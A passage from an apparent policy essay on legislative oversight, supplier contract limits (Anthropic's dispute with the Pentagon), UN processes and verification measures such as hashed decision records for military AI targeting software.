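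Canada has the best model for handling secrecy. A minister there can block a parliamentary committee from reviewing an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends. Malik and colleagues would also require the government to hand over the authorisation record at the start. The committee might have to wait to examine the record, but the government could no longer lose or rewrite the only copy.

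If the duty applied only after officials had made a formal finding about command responsibility, a government could still evade it by never making one. Malik and colleagues call this the real vulnerability of their mechanism. They propose attaching the duty to the authorisation of the system, which has to happen before anyone can use it.

As written, the proposal does not cover decision-support systems, because an officer approves each target. Requiring a notice for every strike would be unworkable. At 340 strikes a day, a committee that spent ten minutes on each notice would need about 57 hours of staff time every day. It would be better to require a notice when a commander authorises targeting software for a campaign, and again when someone changes an important setting. The notice could give the conditions in which testers approved the software, the certainty threshold, the expected number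 of nominations and the number of reviewers. With those figures before the Iran campaign, a committee could have worked out how many minutes reviewers would have for each target.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can try to limit the use of its software through a contract. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic's terms ruled out use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the company refused to remove those limits, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association describes as unprecedented coercive actions against it in February and March. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers.

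In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He did not object to military work in general. The word "lawful" leaves much undecided, because the main American rules on human control of weapons are policy that the Pentagon sets for itself.

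The case for the Pentagon's policy is that elected governments, legislatures and courts should set the limits on military force. A company answers to its owners and customers, and voters cannot remove its executives. If suppliers could forbid lawful operations, one might rule out autonomous weapons while another ruled out helping a particular ally. Commanders also need to know that they can use a tool in an emergency without a dispute over what the contract allows.

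A supplier can legitimately state what its product can safely do, much as a crane's maker states its maximum load. It often knows the product's failures better than the buyer does. It may also decline to sell, and a government that punishes a company for declining gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their products' defects. But a supplier has a much weaker claim to decide which uses of force are acceptable when its product is reliable enough for them, because that is a public question, even if the company's answer is better than the government's.

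Contract terms are an unreliable check in practice. The buyer can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did. A supplier may be unable to see how the buyer uses its model on a classified network, and it can loosen its terms under commercial pressure.

Anthropic's two limits also did not address most of the problems with targeting software. The ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover Claude's reported use in Maven during the Iran campaign, because people approved the strikes, however little time they had. Congress could make better use of what suppliers know by requiring any company that supplies the software to report known error rates and serious faults to a cleared committee as well as to the Pentagon.

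### International rules

National laws don't bind other countries' armies. Three United Nations processes could lead to common standards, but none has yet produced a binding rule for targeting software.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to civil society as well as states.

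Talks on autonomous weapons run separately. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the session planned for 16 to 20 November as a discussion of what could form the basis of a future instrument. On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. This is progress after 13 years of discussion, but governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

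| Process | Does it reach decision-support systems? | Does it bind states? | Could anyone verify compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 | Yes | No | Hardly, since it sets no measurable standard |
| June 2026 exchanges | Yes | No | No, since they were discussions |
| November 2026 decision | No, it concerns autonomous weapons | Undecided | Depends on the text |

Compliance would be difficult to verify even under a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. For decision-support systems, inspectors would need to know things satellite images can't show, such as how long an officer looked at the evidence.

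States could make it harder to alter their decision records undetected. Each night a force could run that day's records through a program that produces a short code, called a cryptographic hash, and publish the code. The code reveals nothing about the targets, but changing even one entry would produce a different code. If a court or an agreed inspector later obtained the records, they could confirm that nobody had altered them since that night. They would still need witnesses and imagery to check whether the entries were true when officers wrote them.

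Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on those designed to attack people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) makes the case for state action. The ICRC's recommendations on the use of decision-support systems are preliminary and more cautious.

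Human Rights Watch goes further on decision-support systems. Together with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, it wants a moratorium on AI-based targeting until states have met several conditions. The systems must not rely on unlawfully gathered or unreliable data. They must work at a speed and scale that users can mentally handle, and people must make informed decisions instead of approving automated ones. All systems must also be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states must be open about how they use them and how they affect civilians. Human Rights Watch also asks for immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force.

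The conditions for lifting the moratorium address the right problems, and a force could test some of them, such as whether reviewers can handle the workload. But the proposal doesn't set the error rate or caseload at which a state would qualify, or say who would decide. A government could therefore end the moratorium immediately or keep it forever. A narrower pause, covering only software that nominates people as targets from indirect signs, would be easier to define and would stop the use with the greatest risk of marking civilians.

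Some governments prefer to rely on their own laws and policies, or on voluntary commitments. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement on autonomous weapons, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The argument for national measures is that IHL already applies to AI, and that a state can revise its directives and tests faster than a conference can amend a treaty, though this also lets a state relax them quickly. Human Rights Watch criticises international initiatives based on "responsible" AI because such vague language can obscure duties that states already have.

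### The objection from military competition

The most common objection to all these limits is that they would help whichever side ignores them. British forces tested a digital targeting system called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. If one army gave up such a system and its enemy did not, its gunners might still be waiting for approval to fire when the enemy's shells arrived. A government that accepted that risk would endanger its own soldiers, and perhaps the civilians they protect.

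This is a serious argument against a total, one-sided moratorium, particularly for defence against artillery and missiles. It is much weaker against records, audits and notices to a legislature. These mostly happen before or after an attack, so hardly any of them would delay a battery returning fire.

Some checks also make a force more effective. Suppose an air force strikes 13,000 targets in a campaign and 10% are mistakes, so it hits 11,700 real targets and makes 1,300 mistakes. Better verification lowers the error rate to 4% but slows the force, so it strikes 5% fewer targets, or 12,350. It then hits 11,856 real targets and makes 494 mistakes. The slower force hits more real targets unless its total strikes fall by more than about 6%. This comparison treats all targets as equally urgent, so it may not hold for mobile launchers that escape while someone checks them.

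Under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. A state may refuse a new restriction because its rivals have not accepted it, but it cannot use that reason to skip a feasible check that IHL already requires.

Restrictions that would reduce a state's military advantage are better suited to agreements between rivals, which depend on verification. States could begin with steps that reveal little, such as publishing the daily codes for their decision records or exchanging methods for testing reviewers. After several years of this, two rivals would have more experience to draw on when negotiating limits on what the software may nominate.
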